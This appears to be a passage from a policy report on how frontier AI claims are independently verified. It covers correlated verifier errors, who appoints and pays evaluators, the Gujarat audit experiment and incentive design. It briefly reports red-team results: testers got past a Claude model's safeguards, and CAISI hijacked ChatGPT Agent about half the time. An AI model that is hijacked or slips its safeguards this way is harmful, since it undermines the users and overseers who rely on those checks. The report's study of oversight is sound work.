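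METR checks many claims across the industry. In 2026 it tested internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, evaluated both companies' models before release, and took on assessments inside both companies. This probably makes good use of scarce experts, who learn from one developer what to look for at another. But if METR's methods miss a fault, both companies' models may pass with it. A sponsor that looks only at one developer's table would not see this shared risk.

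### What public bodies should check themselves

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) give the most systematic answer in *Public vs Private Bodies*. They divide audits by subject (the company's governance, its security or the model itself) and by task (designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it). For each combination, they ask three questions in turn.

1. How *critical* is it? An audit is more critical if a failure could badly harm outsiders, the risks are poorly understood, the information is sensitive, or checking the developer's claim is expensive. The more critical it is, the stronger the case for a public body or an auditor that one appoints.
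2. Who can do it *efficiently*? When criticality is low, the work should go to whoever already has, or can most easily build, the staff, expertise and access.
3. Which auditor *suits* the task, given the first two answers?

They derive this logic from nine auditing regimes in high-risk US industries. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. In radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

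For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies participate directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could audit governance and security and run tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs. Public bodies in jurisdictions as large as the US or EU might need hundreds of employees for this, though Stein and colleagues call their staffing estimates rough.

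The paper describes who audits what in other industries but does not measure whether those audits work. It assumes that a regime is effective when the type of auditor fits the type of risk. That assumption matters because heavy public involvement in aviation did not prevent the failures of the Boeing 737 MAX. Matching auditors to risks is therefore a good way to decide where public staff are most needed, but it is weaker evidence that they will find faults.

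Public bodies have since done some of what the paper recommends. In 2024 the US and UK institutes ran their first joint pre-release evaluation, testing the biological, cyber and software abilities of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that testers got it to give answers that its safeguards should have prevented. In 2025 the US institute, CAISI, found two unknown security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that CAISI first thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents. The resulting attack, which OpenAI's own testing had missed, worked about half the time.

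Developers agreed to these tests voluntarily. In the autumn 2026 programmes, private organisations got the closest looks at unreleased models and training runs, although these are the tests that Stein and colleagues most want public bodies to join. This may be because METR and Apollo have the expertise now, and few public agencies could supply a team for four months. The paper's distinction between collecting evidence and judging it suggests a compromise: a small public team could judge the evidence that Apollo collects on subversion, and concentrate its own testing on biological and cyber claims, for which it may have classified information that nobody else can use.

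### When a second verifier is worth having

Suppose each of two verifiers misses 20% of the faults in a claim. If p is the chance that one of them misses a fault, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two verifiers each miss 20% of faults and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), both miss the same fault in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. At a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 0.04 + (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 12%. The second verifier then catches only 40% of the faults the first one missed, compared with 80% if their errors were independent.

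Verifiers may also do less when they share a claim. The last row of the table applies the 25% drop from Cymek's monitoring experiment to both verifiers, so each finds 60% of faults instead of 80%.

| Arrangement | Faults missed, independent errors | Faults missed, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 20% | 20% |
| Two verifiers, full effort | 4% | 12% |
| Two verifiers, each finding 25% fewer faults | 16% | 28% |

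After the drop in effort, the pair still does slightly better than one verifier if their errors are independent, but worse if their errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the pair's advantage disappears once each verifier's detection rate falls from 80% to about 69%.

To decide whether a second check is worth its cost, a sponsor has to put a value on the faults it would catch. Suppose the claim has a 10% chance of being false and a missed fault causes the public a loss of 100 units. With one verifier, which has a 20% chance of missing the fault, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 units. Adding an independent second verifier reduces the expected loss to 0.4 units, so it is worth 1.6, while a correlated one reduces it to 1.2 and is worth 0.8. If the second check costs 1 unit, only the independent one is worth buying.

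A mediocre second verifier whose errors are independent of the first's can be a better choice than a more skilled one whose errors are correlated with them. An independent verifier that misses half of all faults would reduce joint misses to 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, compared with 12% for the more skilled one. Sponsors tend to want the most respected specialist as the second verifier, but they should first ask whether that specialist would use the same tests as the first verifier.

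The sponsor could also spend the money on giving the first verifier more time. If the verifier's second fortnight were as productive as its first, it would find 80% of the remaining faults, leaving 4% of all faults undetected, the same as with two independent verifiers. A second organisation is worth the extra contracts and access only if the first has blind spots that more time would not fix.

### Where shared errors come from

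*Shared tools* are the easiest source to spot. METR (2026) disclosed that, for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied access to the model, a setup guide for the software that runs it as an agent, and written answers to a questionnaire. This support saves time and prevents mistakes that would make a model look weaker than it is. But if the recommended setup suppresses an ability, every evaluator that follows the guide will underestimate the model in the same way.

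Evaluators who use AI to do the checking can make the same errors if they rely on the same underlying model. The people who investigated the Hugging Face breach had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. If two evaluators use agents built on the same model, both may overlook the same passage in a transcript. If that model is also the one under review, the agents may have the same fault the evaluators are looking for.

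Buying models from different companies only partly solves this. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. The formula for independent auditors in Section 2 implies an average correlation of about 0.44 between the judges.

*Evidence that the developer selects* can mislead several verifiers at once, even if they are otherwise independent. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report drew on existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR also had its own earlier measurements of Claude models, so it did not depend entirely on what Anthropic gave it. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR noted that Anthropic's section on automated research relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey.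 If the survey had asked the wrong people, a second reviewer given the same summary would have been misled too.

A digital signature can prove that nobody has altered a record, but not that the record is complete. *Who Audits Whom* describes a register of 3,413 public web addresses from which 82 had to be left out because the software might have read only part of the content. In most cases it had stopped exactly at its size limit. The paper proposes that each important record state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what was excluded. An evaluator that receives 10,000 transcripts from a developer should ask for the same three facts.

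*Hard faults* make verifiers' errors correlated even when the verifiers share nothing. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program written independently to one specification failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The usual explanation is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Two evaluators with different staff, tools and evidence may still both give up before finding a safeguard weakness that takes weeks to uncover.

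The paper's model of shared failures helps to show how much a sponsor could gain by separating the verifiers. The 12% in the table would arise, for example, if a shared component made both verifiers miss 11% of faults, and each independently missed 10% of the rest:

0.111 + (0.889 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.12.

Once two verifiers share a test suite, adding a third that uses it helps very little. It would reduce joint misses only from 12% to 11.2%, whereas a third verifier with independent errors that misses 20% of faults would reduce them to 2.4%.

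A sponsor can roughly estimate the correlation by asking each evaluator which tests, models and developer documents its conclusion depends on. Where two evaluators name the same item, one of them should use something else, at least for the most dangerous claims.

### When redundancy backfires

Sagan's 2004 paper on guarding nuclear sites gives three reasons why extra protection can reduce security. A single failure can defeat all the layers. People can leave the work to each other. People who feel better protected may take greater risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

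All three have counterparts in AI. The first two are shared errors and reduced effort in larger groups. The third, overcompensation, would mean a developer releasing a riskier model because several respected organisations have looked at it. In the example above, a correlated second verifier reduces misses from 20% to 12%. If the developer responded by letting the share of faulty models rise from 10% to 17%, the public would be no safer. With an independent second verifier, that share would have to rise to 50% to cancel the benefit.

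Only shared failures reduced security in Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, which partly rebuts Sagan. The laboratory evidence in Section 3 also counts against his argument, since pairs usually found at least as much as one person. Neither result is much evidence about overcompensation, because the participants in those experiments were not deciding how much risk to take.

More access also creates more opportunities for theft. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. If a second verifier had a 1% chance of leaking something worth 100 units, the expected loss would be 1 unit. In the worked example, that is more than the 0.8 units a correlated second verifier was worth before fees, but less than the 1.6 units an independent one was worth. Sagan's warning therefore applies most strongly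 to a second verifier that mostly repeats the first one's work.

### Separate, sequential and sealed checking

Two verifiers can work *separately* on the same claim, without seeing each other's results. This protects their independence, but they may spend much of their time on the same easily found faults. If they work *sequentially*, the second can start from the first one's report.

When verifiers check a model in sequence, the second can skip any version in which the first finds a serious fault. This saves few checks if faults are rare. For example, if 10% of models are faulty and the first verifier finds 80% of the faults, the second check is unnecessary in only 8% of cases.

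The main advantage of going second is knowing what the first verifier did not try. If a report lists 40 kinds of attack on a safeguard, the second verifier can try others. Its misses may then be negatively correlated with the first verifier's. A correlation of −0.1 would lower the rate of joint misses to 2.4%, from 4% if the misses were independent. But the second verifier may instead trust the report and search less, as happened in Cymek's image-search experiment.

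Sealed findings offer most of both advantages:

1. Each verifier searches on its own and deposits a dated list of its tests and findings with the sponsor or a regulator.
2. Nobody sees another verifier's list until everyone has deposited one.
3. The verifiers then exchange lists and spend their remaining time on areas that none of them tested.

A finding that needs urgent repair should go to the developer at once, with a copy in the sealed file.

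Anthropic's arrangement with METR has a similar barrier, though its main purpose seems to be confidentiality. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This could keep the two groups' first judgements somewhat separate. They still share an employer and probably many methods, so they should not count as two independent verifiers.

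Sealed lists also let the sponsor estimate how many faults everybody missed. Ecologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. Suppose evaluator A finds eight faults, B finds six, and four appear on both lists. B found half of A's faults, so if the two searched independently, B probably found about half of all faults. That makes about 12 in total:

8 × 6 / 4 = 12.

Together they found ten different faults, so about two remain.

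This estimate is too optimistic when the evaluators tend to find the same faults. If both use the same tests, all six of B's faults may be on A's list, and the formula then gives a total of eight, with none left to find. The formula also gives no usable estimate when the lists don't overlap, and with numbers this small it is only a rough guide. A low estimate is reassuring only if the evaluators used different tools and evidence.

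### One objection or one approval

When verifiers disagree, the sponsor can let any one objection block approval, or it can accept one approval as enough. Suppose again that each of two verifiers misses 20% of faulty models and wrongly objects to 10% of sound ones. The table uses the same correlation between the verifiers for both kinds of error.

| Rule | Faulty models approved, independent / correlation of 0.5 | Sound models blocked, independent / correlation of 0.5 |
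|---|---|---|
| One verifier decides | 20% / 20% | 10% / 10% |
| One objection blocks | 4% / 12% | 19% / 14.5% |
| One approval suffices | 36% / 28% | 1% / 5.5% |

If one approval suffices, adding a second verifier makes the public less safe, because a faulty model gets through whenever either verifier misses the fault. No sponsor would choose this rule for a dangerous claim, but a developer can create it in effect by hiring a second evaluator after the first objects, then showing the regulator only the favorable report. A regulator can prevent this by requiring developers to disclose every evaluation they commission, including unfinished ones.

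The rule also affects how hard the verifiers search. With the costs from Section 2 and k = 0.8, two verifiers each choose an effort of 0.44 if one objection blocks. If one approval suffices, a verifier's search matters only when the other verifier also finds the fault. Each verifier's best choice is then 0.8 times the other's effort, so the only equilibrium is for neither to search. Real evaluators would still do some work to protect their reputations, but this rule gives them little reason to do it well.

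Letting one objection block approval catches far more faults but also causes more false alarms. The sponsor can reduce the false alarms by sending every objection to a third party, which should examine the evidence rather than start a new search. Suppose this reviewer wrongly dismisses 2% of justified objections and upholds 10% of mistaken ones. With independent verifiers, the share of faulty models approved rises only from 4% to 5.9%, while the share of sound models blocked falls from 19% to 1.9%. If the reviewer instead repeated the whole search and missed 20% of faults, 23% of faulty models would be approved, more than with a single verifier.

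Larger panels often vote, and *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem* (Mukhopadhaya, 2003) shows that a larger jury can make worse decisions than a smaller one when paying attention takes effort. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, which leaves out that effort, a majority is more likely to be right as a group grows, as long as its members judge independently and are each right more often than not.

A member's vote changes the panel's decision only when the other members are evenly split. If each member is right 80% of the time, the others split evenly 32% of the time in a panel of three, but only 2.6% of the time in a panel of eleven. A member that cares only about the decision therefore has about a twelfth as much reason to study the evidence in the larger panel.

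Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, studies the panel's size and voting rule together. He finds that requiring a large majority to overturn the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough. If approval has to be unanimous, one member's approval makes a difference only when all the others approve too. When a panel of five considers a sound model, the other four all approve 24% of the time if each wrongly objects to 30% of sound models, and 81% of the time if each wrongly objects to 5%. A sponsor that gives every evaluator a veto should therefore use a small panel and give its members enough time and access to be accurate.

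These theories suit questions of judgement, such as whether Anthropic's evidence on automated research is adequate, but not faults that can be demonstrated. When CAISI had a working attack on ChatGPT Agent, clean reports from other testers would have been irrelevant, no matter how many there were, because anyone could run the attack and see whether it worked. Sponsors should use votes only for claims that nobody can settle by demonstration, and treat a single reproducible fault as decisive for the rest.

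## Who appoints and pays the evaluators

In Section 5, a sponsor chose the verifiers. In frontier AI, the developer usually chooses its outside evaluators and often pays them. Under this arrangement, known as *auditee-pays*, an evaluator can have good reasons to check less even when it works alone and so can't free ride on others.

### How the developer's choice weakens a check

An evaluator normally hopes to test the developer's next model too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each yearly job earns it a profit of 1 unit and that it values each year's profit at 80% of the previous year's. Its future business with the developer is then worth 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 4 units. If reporting an unwelcome finding lowers its chance of keeping the client by 25 percentage points, the report costs it an expected 1 unit. If an omission has only a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty must exceed 20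 units, or 20 years' profit, to make reporting more profitable than omitting. An evaluator that expects to play down unwelcome findings also has little reason to look for them.

Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators competing for a developer's contracts may consciously or unconsciously favour the result it prefers. The problem is worse in frontier AI because there are so few developers that an evaluator who loses one as a client can lose much of its market.

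An evaluator has more to lose from an unwelcome finding if it also does consulting work. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied the garages that test cars for New York State, most of which also service and repair cars. The state fixes the price of a test, so a garage can't charge more for a pass, but a satisfied driver may bring it repair work worth thousands of dollars a year. Similarly, an AI evaluator might help a developer build its safeguards or advise the developer's customers. If this work earns 5 units a year on top of the 1 unit from testing, an unwelcome finding costs the evaluator 6 units instead of 1, and the penalty needed to keep it honest rises to 120. An evaluator that helped design a safeguard would also be checking its own work.

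The developer's freedom to choose causes trouble even if every evaluator reports exactly what it finds. Suppose evaluators differ in skill and strictness, so that their chances of approving a faulty model are spread evenly between 10% and 50%. An evaluator picked at random approves a faulty model 30% of the time. If the developer knows which of n evaluators is the most lenient and picks that one, the average chance of approval is

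10% + 40% × n/(n + 1).

A developer that doesn't know which evaluators are lenient can keep hiring them until one approves, as in Section 5. If each evaluator has a 30% chance of wrongly approving the system and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n evaluators approves is 1 − 0.7^n.

| Evaluators available | Faulty models approved, random assignment | Developer picks the most lenient | Developer tries all until one approves |
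|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 37% | 51% |
| 5 | 30% | 43% | 83% |
| 10 | 30% | 46% | 97% |

Each evaluator in this example searches as hard as it would alone, so there is no free riding. Adding evaluators still reduces scrutiny, because the developer has more chances of finding a weak one. The figures in the last column are exaggerated if evaluators tend to miss the same faults. A developer that wants to find its faults could use the same freedom to hire the strictest evaluator, but the people relying on the report can't easily tell which kind of developer they are dealing with.

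### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who appoints and pays auditors comes from audits of factory pollution in India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers knew of no market where anyone but the audited party directly hired the auditor, so they set one up with the pollution regulator of the state of Gujarat.

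Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire certified auditors, who visited three times a year and reported their measurements to the regulator. The rules included sensible safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

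The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, the researchers applied a package of four changes to 233 of them, chosen at random:

1. *Random assignment.* The researchers assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant had to use it.
2. *A central fund.* The fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
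3. *Re-checks.* Technicians from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the technicians also made unannounced visits to some of the other plants, whose auditors did not know that anyone might check their readings. The table compares the two systems at that time. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

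| | Plants hired and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Technicians' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the technicians found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors evidently preferred figures that met the limit without looking too good. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the 39% in the table shows that some auditors were still inventing or adjusting results.

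In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported higher pollution when the fund paid them. A firm's honesty therefore depended partly on who had hired it, and the improvement cannot have come only from better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, with nearly all of the improvement in water pollution. The size of this effect is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for much of it. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

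The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because mainly the worst polluters cleaned up. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70% of cases when readings exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when they were less than one and a half times the limit. An honest report on an AI model may likewise change little if the developer loses nothing when its claim turns out to be false.

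### Why the parts are hard to separate

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The researchers didn't have enough plants to test the parts separately, and some parts would probably not work alone:

- With higher pay but no re-checks, an auditor could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant.
- With re-checks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients.
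- With random assignment but too low a fee, the auditor could not afford to take the readings.

Bonuses for accuracy began a year after the other changes, so the timing gives some evidence of their separate effect. When they started, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This is consistent with auditors reporting more honestly to earn the bonuses, but the researchers had to assume that nothing else changed at the same time. A sponsor that can afford only one part of the system would therefore have to guess which to choose.

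Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They caution that the result covers only two years, after which the people doing the re-checks might start to collude with auditors. They had also raised the money for the fund themselves, so the experiment did not test whether plants would have resisted a levy.

Frontier AI audits differ from the Gujarat audits in two ways. First, a technician can remeasure a chimney's emissions ten days later and get a comparable number, while two competent evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a safety argument is convincing. Second, Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms taking part each year, more than the new system needed, but only one or two AI evaluators may be competent to check a specialised claim. Choosing between two evaluators by lottery gives little protection if one is much weaker.

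Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. For such cases, the researchers suggest assigning the same auditor for longer than a year. A sponsor could assign an evaluator to a developer for a fixed term of, say, three years and rule out early dismissal over its findings. The evaluator would have time to learn, and its next job would depend on the sponsor.

### Competition in emission tests and credit ratings

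Evidence from vehicle testing suggests that competition makes testers better at whatever the people choosing them want. This matters for independent verification organisations (IVOs) because their supporters often count on competition to keep them good. Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million emission tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State. After allowing for the cars' age, model, mileage and neighbourhood, they found that each additional facility within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. Since only about 7% of cars fail, slightly more than 1% of the cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first competitor had roughly three times that effect.

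Competition was not randomly assigned, and garages that are close together might differ in other ways. But the pattern fits garages trying to keep their customers:

- Facilities that tested only their own organisation's fleet, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when others were nearby.
- The effect disappeared for cars built from 2001 onwards, whose test was harder to manipulate.
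- It was also absent for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

The effect is small next to the amount of cheating. The paper cites earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York, which estimate that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. Removing local competition would leave most of the problem in place. The result for newer cars is the most encouraging for AI. If a test leaves little room to adjust the outcome, a developer gains less by choosing a lenient evaluator.

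New garages reacted to nearby competitors about four times as strongly as established ones, although they were slightly stricter where they had no competition. About three-quarters of the new garages closed within two years, so each customer mattered a great deal. Most of the IVOs that the new state laws attract will also be new, with few clients and no reputation to protect.

Credit ratings, which show how likely a borrower is to repay, follow a similar pattern with far fewer competitors. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the industry until Fitch became a serious third competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch's presence grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also corresponded less closely to the interest rates that investors demanded and became worse at predicting default. This is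 a correlation over time, so other changes in the market could have contributed, and it may not hold for every kind of rating. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which studies government ratings, finds that agencies' strategies vary over the economic cycle.

Who pays also seems to matter. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

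Keeping the number of evaluators small does not solve the problem. Duflo and colleagues point out that even very concentrated markets in the US have failed to keep reports reliable, although in theory a firm with few rivals has a valuable reputation to protect and less fear of losing clients. Competition is also not always harmful. The same researchers found some evidence that more accurate auditors in Gujarat could charge higher prices, so some plants apparently valued a good reputation. Competition should help more if evaluators compete to please someone who wants to find the faults.

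### How frontier evaluators are paid now

Evaluators are currently funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR takes no fees from AI companies but, as Section 1 noted, still depends on them for access. By contrast, Kalkar and colleagues cite Anthropic's partnership with Accenture as a case of a developer commissioning and paying for its own evaluation. Although their funding differs, Anthropic chose both METR and Accenture as evaluators.

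Accenture may depend less on the fee than a small specialist would, because it has many other clients. But a large consultancy may also sell Anthropic other services, so readers of its reports should ask what those services are and whether the staff who sell them have any say over the evaluation. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, US law restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. An AI developer and its evaluator could accept a similar restriction by contract, or at least publish the value of all the work they do for each other.

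Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships, and they propose standard terms that would make it harder for a developer to shop around for an evaluator. They also suggest waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors. These measures are useful, but Gujarat had rules against long relationships and false reports, and auditors there still invented readings when the plants they audited hired and paid them.

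New laws may entrench the practice of auditees paying their auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that under the leading IVO proposals, including the federal FRONTIER AI Act, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Mandatory certification also creates demand from companies that want a certificate as cheaply as possible, as many plants in Gujarat apparently did.

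Licensing would help if the agency could tell good evaluators from bad ones. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the agency refused a licence to every evaluator that approves more than 30% of faulty models. With ten licensed evaluators, the most lenient would approve 28% of faulty models on average, compared with 46% without licensing. But Gujarat's auditors all had certificates, and an agency that checks only qualifications and written procedures would probably license some lenient evaluators.

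### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the auditee pay but recommend none of them, because there is little evidence on how well they work. They consider payment by insurers or regulators particularly promising.

**Philanthropic funding** is the easiest to start because it needs neither a law nor the developers' agreement to pay. The strongest objection is that evaluators then depend on donors who can change their priorities or run out of money. Donors can also free ride on each other, and they can't make a developer give evaluators access. Philanthropy suits new methods and independent research better than a permanent duty to check every release.

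**An industry levy** would make all developers contribute, whether or not they want a particular evaluation. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of auditing. As a rough guide, they put the annual funding of the UK AI Security Institute at £66 million, which would be £11 million each if six developers shared it equally. The main danger is industry control of the fund, because developers who choose its managers can favour lenient evaluators as a group, without each having to shop for one. If the levy is voluntary, a developer that dislikes the reports can also stop paying.

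Existing institutions show that the party that pays need not be the one in control. Kalkar and colleagues describe five:

| Institution | Who pays | Who controls the money or the work |
|---|---|---|
| US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | Public companies and broker-dealers, by law | An independent nonprofit that a federal agency supervises |
| UK reviews of financial firms by a "skilled person" | The firm under review | The financial regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer |
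| Meta Oversight Board | Meta | A trust with separate trustees |
| International Accord, on safety in clothing factories | Brands that have signed, on a sliding scale | A jointly funded secretariat |
| Health Effects Institute | The US environmental regulator and the motor industry | Research and review committees independent of the sponsors |

Meta put $130 million into its Oversight Board's trust for the first six years and cannot take it back, but the board still relies on Meta for further payments. The PCAOB has more secure funding because companies that don't pay face legal action. It is a model for collecting money but not for appointing auditors, because public companies still choose the audit firms it oversees.

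**A regulator-run pool** is closest to the Gujarat system. In Kalkar and colleagues' version, developers pay compulsory fees in advance and a fund administrator chooses the evaluators. IVOs bid by submitting an evaluation plan. The administrator rejects bidders that lack the necessary expertise, security or staff before comparing prices. If several IVOs qualify, it rotates the work between them or selects competitively. A developer can object to an evaluator that has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it cannot choose the replacement.

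This design seems better suited to frontier AI than a pure lottery, because it takes expertise into account. Evaluators would still compete, but for a different customer. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. Everyone who wrote the paper belongs to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have an interest in a well-funded market, but their design addresses the weaknesses that the Gujarat experiment exposed.

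The strongest objection is that every evaluator would depend on one buyer. An administrator under political pressure could stop giving work to IVOs whose findings embarrassed the government or a favoured company. The administrator might also lack the expertise to recognise a good plan, and so reward familiar names or low prices. The paper recommends published selection rules and fixed terms for the people who choose evaluators, which would reduce the risk of political interference but do little about a lack of expertise. Several of the necessary bodies also don't exist yet, so developers that want outside checks in 2027 need another arrangement.

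**Insurers** would lose their own money by misjudging risk if developers had to carry liability insurance, as an AI Frontiers essay proposes. LawAI, which republished the essay, argues that insurers want to reduce risks so they can offer cheaper policies and limit claims. Car insurers, for instance, offer safety training and use devices that monitor driving.

An insurer will pay for a check only if the check saves more in claims than it costs. Suppose a fault could cause a loss of 1,000 units, and checking reduces the chance of that loss from 2% to 0.5%. An insurer that covers the whole loss saves an average of 15 units, so it will pay 5 for the check. If the policy pays out no more than 100 units, the insurer saves only 1.5 and won't buy the check. This is a serious problem for biological weapons or loss of control, where the damage could exceed anything an insurer could pay. An insurer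 also has no financial reason to look for harms that nobody could trace back to the developer.

A more immediate objection is that insurers can't see the risks they would be pricing. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers don't know which models their customers use, for what, or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify such things. These remarks concern companies that use AI, and an insurer could require a model's developer to disclose much more as a condition of cover. The insurer would want an accurate evaluation, but it would need to hire the same scarce evaluators as everyone else, so getting one would be no easier.

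**Payment by users** would let those who need accurate information, such as hospitals and banks, choose the evaluator, much as when investors pay for credit ratings. However, users would tend to free ride on one another. A group of hospitals could buy a check jointly, but each would be tempted to stay out and read the results later.

The more serious problem with charging users is that they are often not the people in danger. A bank cares whether a model gives its customers wrong advice, but has little commercial reason to pay for a test of whether the model helps strangers make a weapon. Users also rarely have the information an evaluator would need. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers should pay instead, because they profit from the systems and know more about the risks. User payments are therefore better suited to checking particular products, such as a medical assistant, than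 to testing for the dangers that make frontier models a public concern.

Until a law creates a pool, a developer could imitate one by paying a fixed fee in advance to an outside trustee, who would appoint the evaluator for several releases. Credit ratings offer a partial precedent. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to upfront payment for their ratings. Paying in advance keeps a client from withholding the fee over a bad result, but the client can still choose another agency next time, so the AI developer would also have to give the trustee the power to appoint the evaluator.

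## Rewards, re-checks and planted faults

An independent trustee can stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator, but the trustee still has to decide what to pay for. If it pays for each fault found, the evaluator loses its reason to check once faults become rare, as in the inspection game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check costs the evaluator $10,000 and has an 80% chance of finding an existing fault, and that the trustee pays $100,000 per fault found. Checking then covers its cost only if at least 12.5% of claims are false. Tripling the payment would only lower this threshold to about 4%.

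### Paying for catches or withholding pay for misses

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares this kind of bounty with a fee that the evaluator loses if it misses something. In the paper's model, a government licenses private evaluators, much like IVOs, and requires AI companies to use one.

1. Each evaluator decides whether to invest in good staff and tools, which costs it 1 unit. If it invests, it catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. Otherwise it catches none.
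2. The companies see what the evaluator decided and then choose whether to develop safely. Cutting corners is faster, but a company that gets caught has to slow down.
3. The government pays the evaluator 1.2 units per company. Under a *bounty incentive*, it pays only for catching an unsafe company. Under a *vigilant incentive*, it always pays unless the evaluator let an unsafe company through.

The table applies the paper's formulas to these values, which its main simulations use. It shows what an evaluator earns after costs.

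| How companies behave | Bounty, invests | Bounty, doesn't invest | Vigilant, invests | Vigilant, doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the evaluator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most because it covers the companies that an evaluator can influence. Under the bounty, an evaluator that invests deters these companies from behaving unsafely, so it has nothing to catch and earns no bounty, however large the bounty is. Under the vigilant incentive, the same evaluator keeps its fee, while one that didn't invest loses it. Investing is therefore worthwhile as long as the fee exceeds 1 unit, the extra cost of doing the job well.

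Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 evaluators and 50 companies that copy their more successful peers. With bounties, evaluators ended up not investing, and companies behaved as though nobody were checking. With vigilant incentives, many evaluators, but not all, invested where society wanted companies to be safer than competition would make them. The top row of the table shows part of the reason. Once companies are always safe, an evaluator earns more by not investing, so some stop investing and unsafe behaviour returns. If companies are always unsafe, no evaluator gains by being the first to invest unless the fee exceeds about 2.8 units. Bova and colleagues warn against fees that high, because evaluators would then slow companies down even where the risks are too small to justify it.

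They also point out that bounties tempt evaluators to exaggerate or invent faults, and that a reputation for finding faults creates a similar temptation. Evaluators of frontier models already face something like this, since a serious finding is their best publicity.

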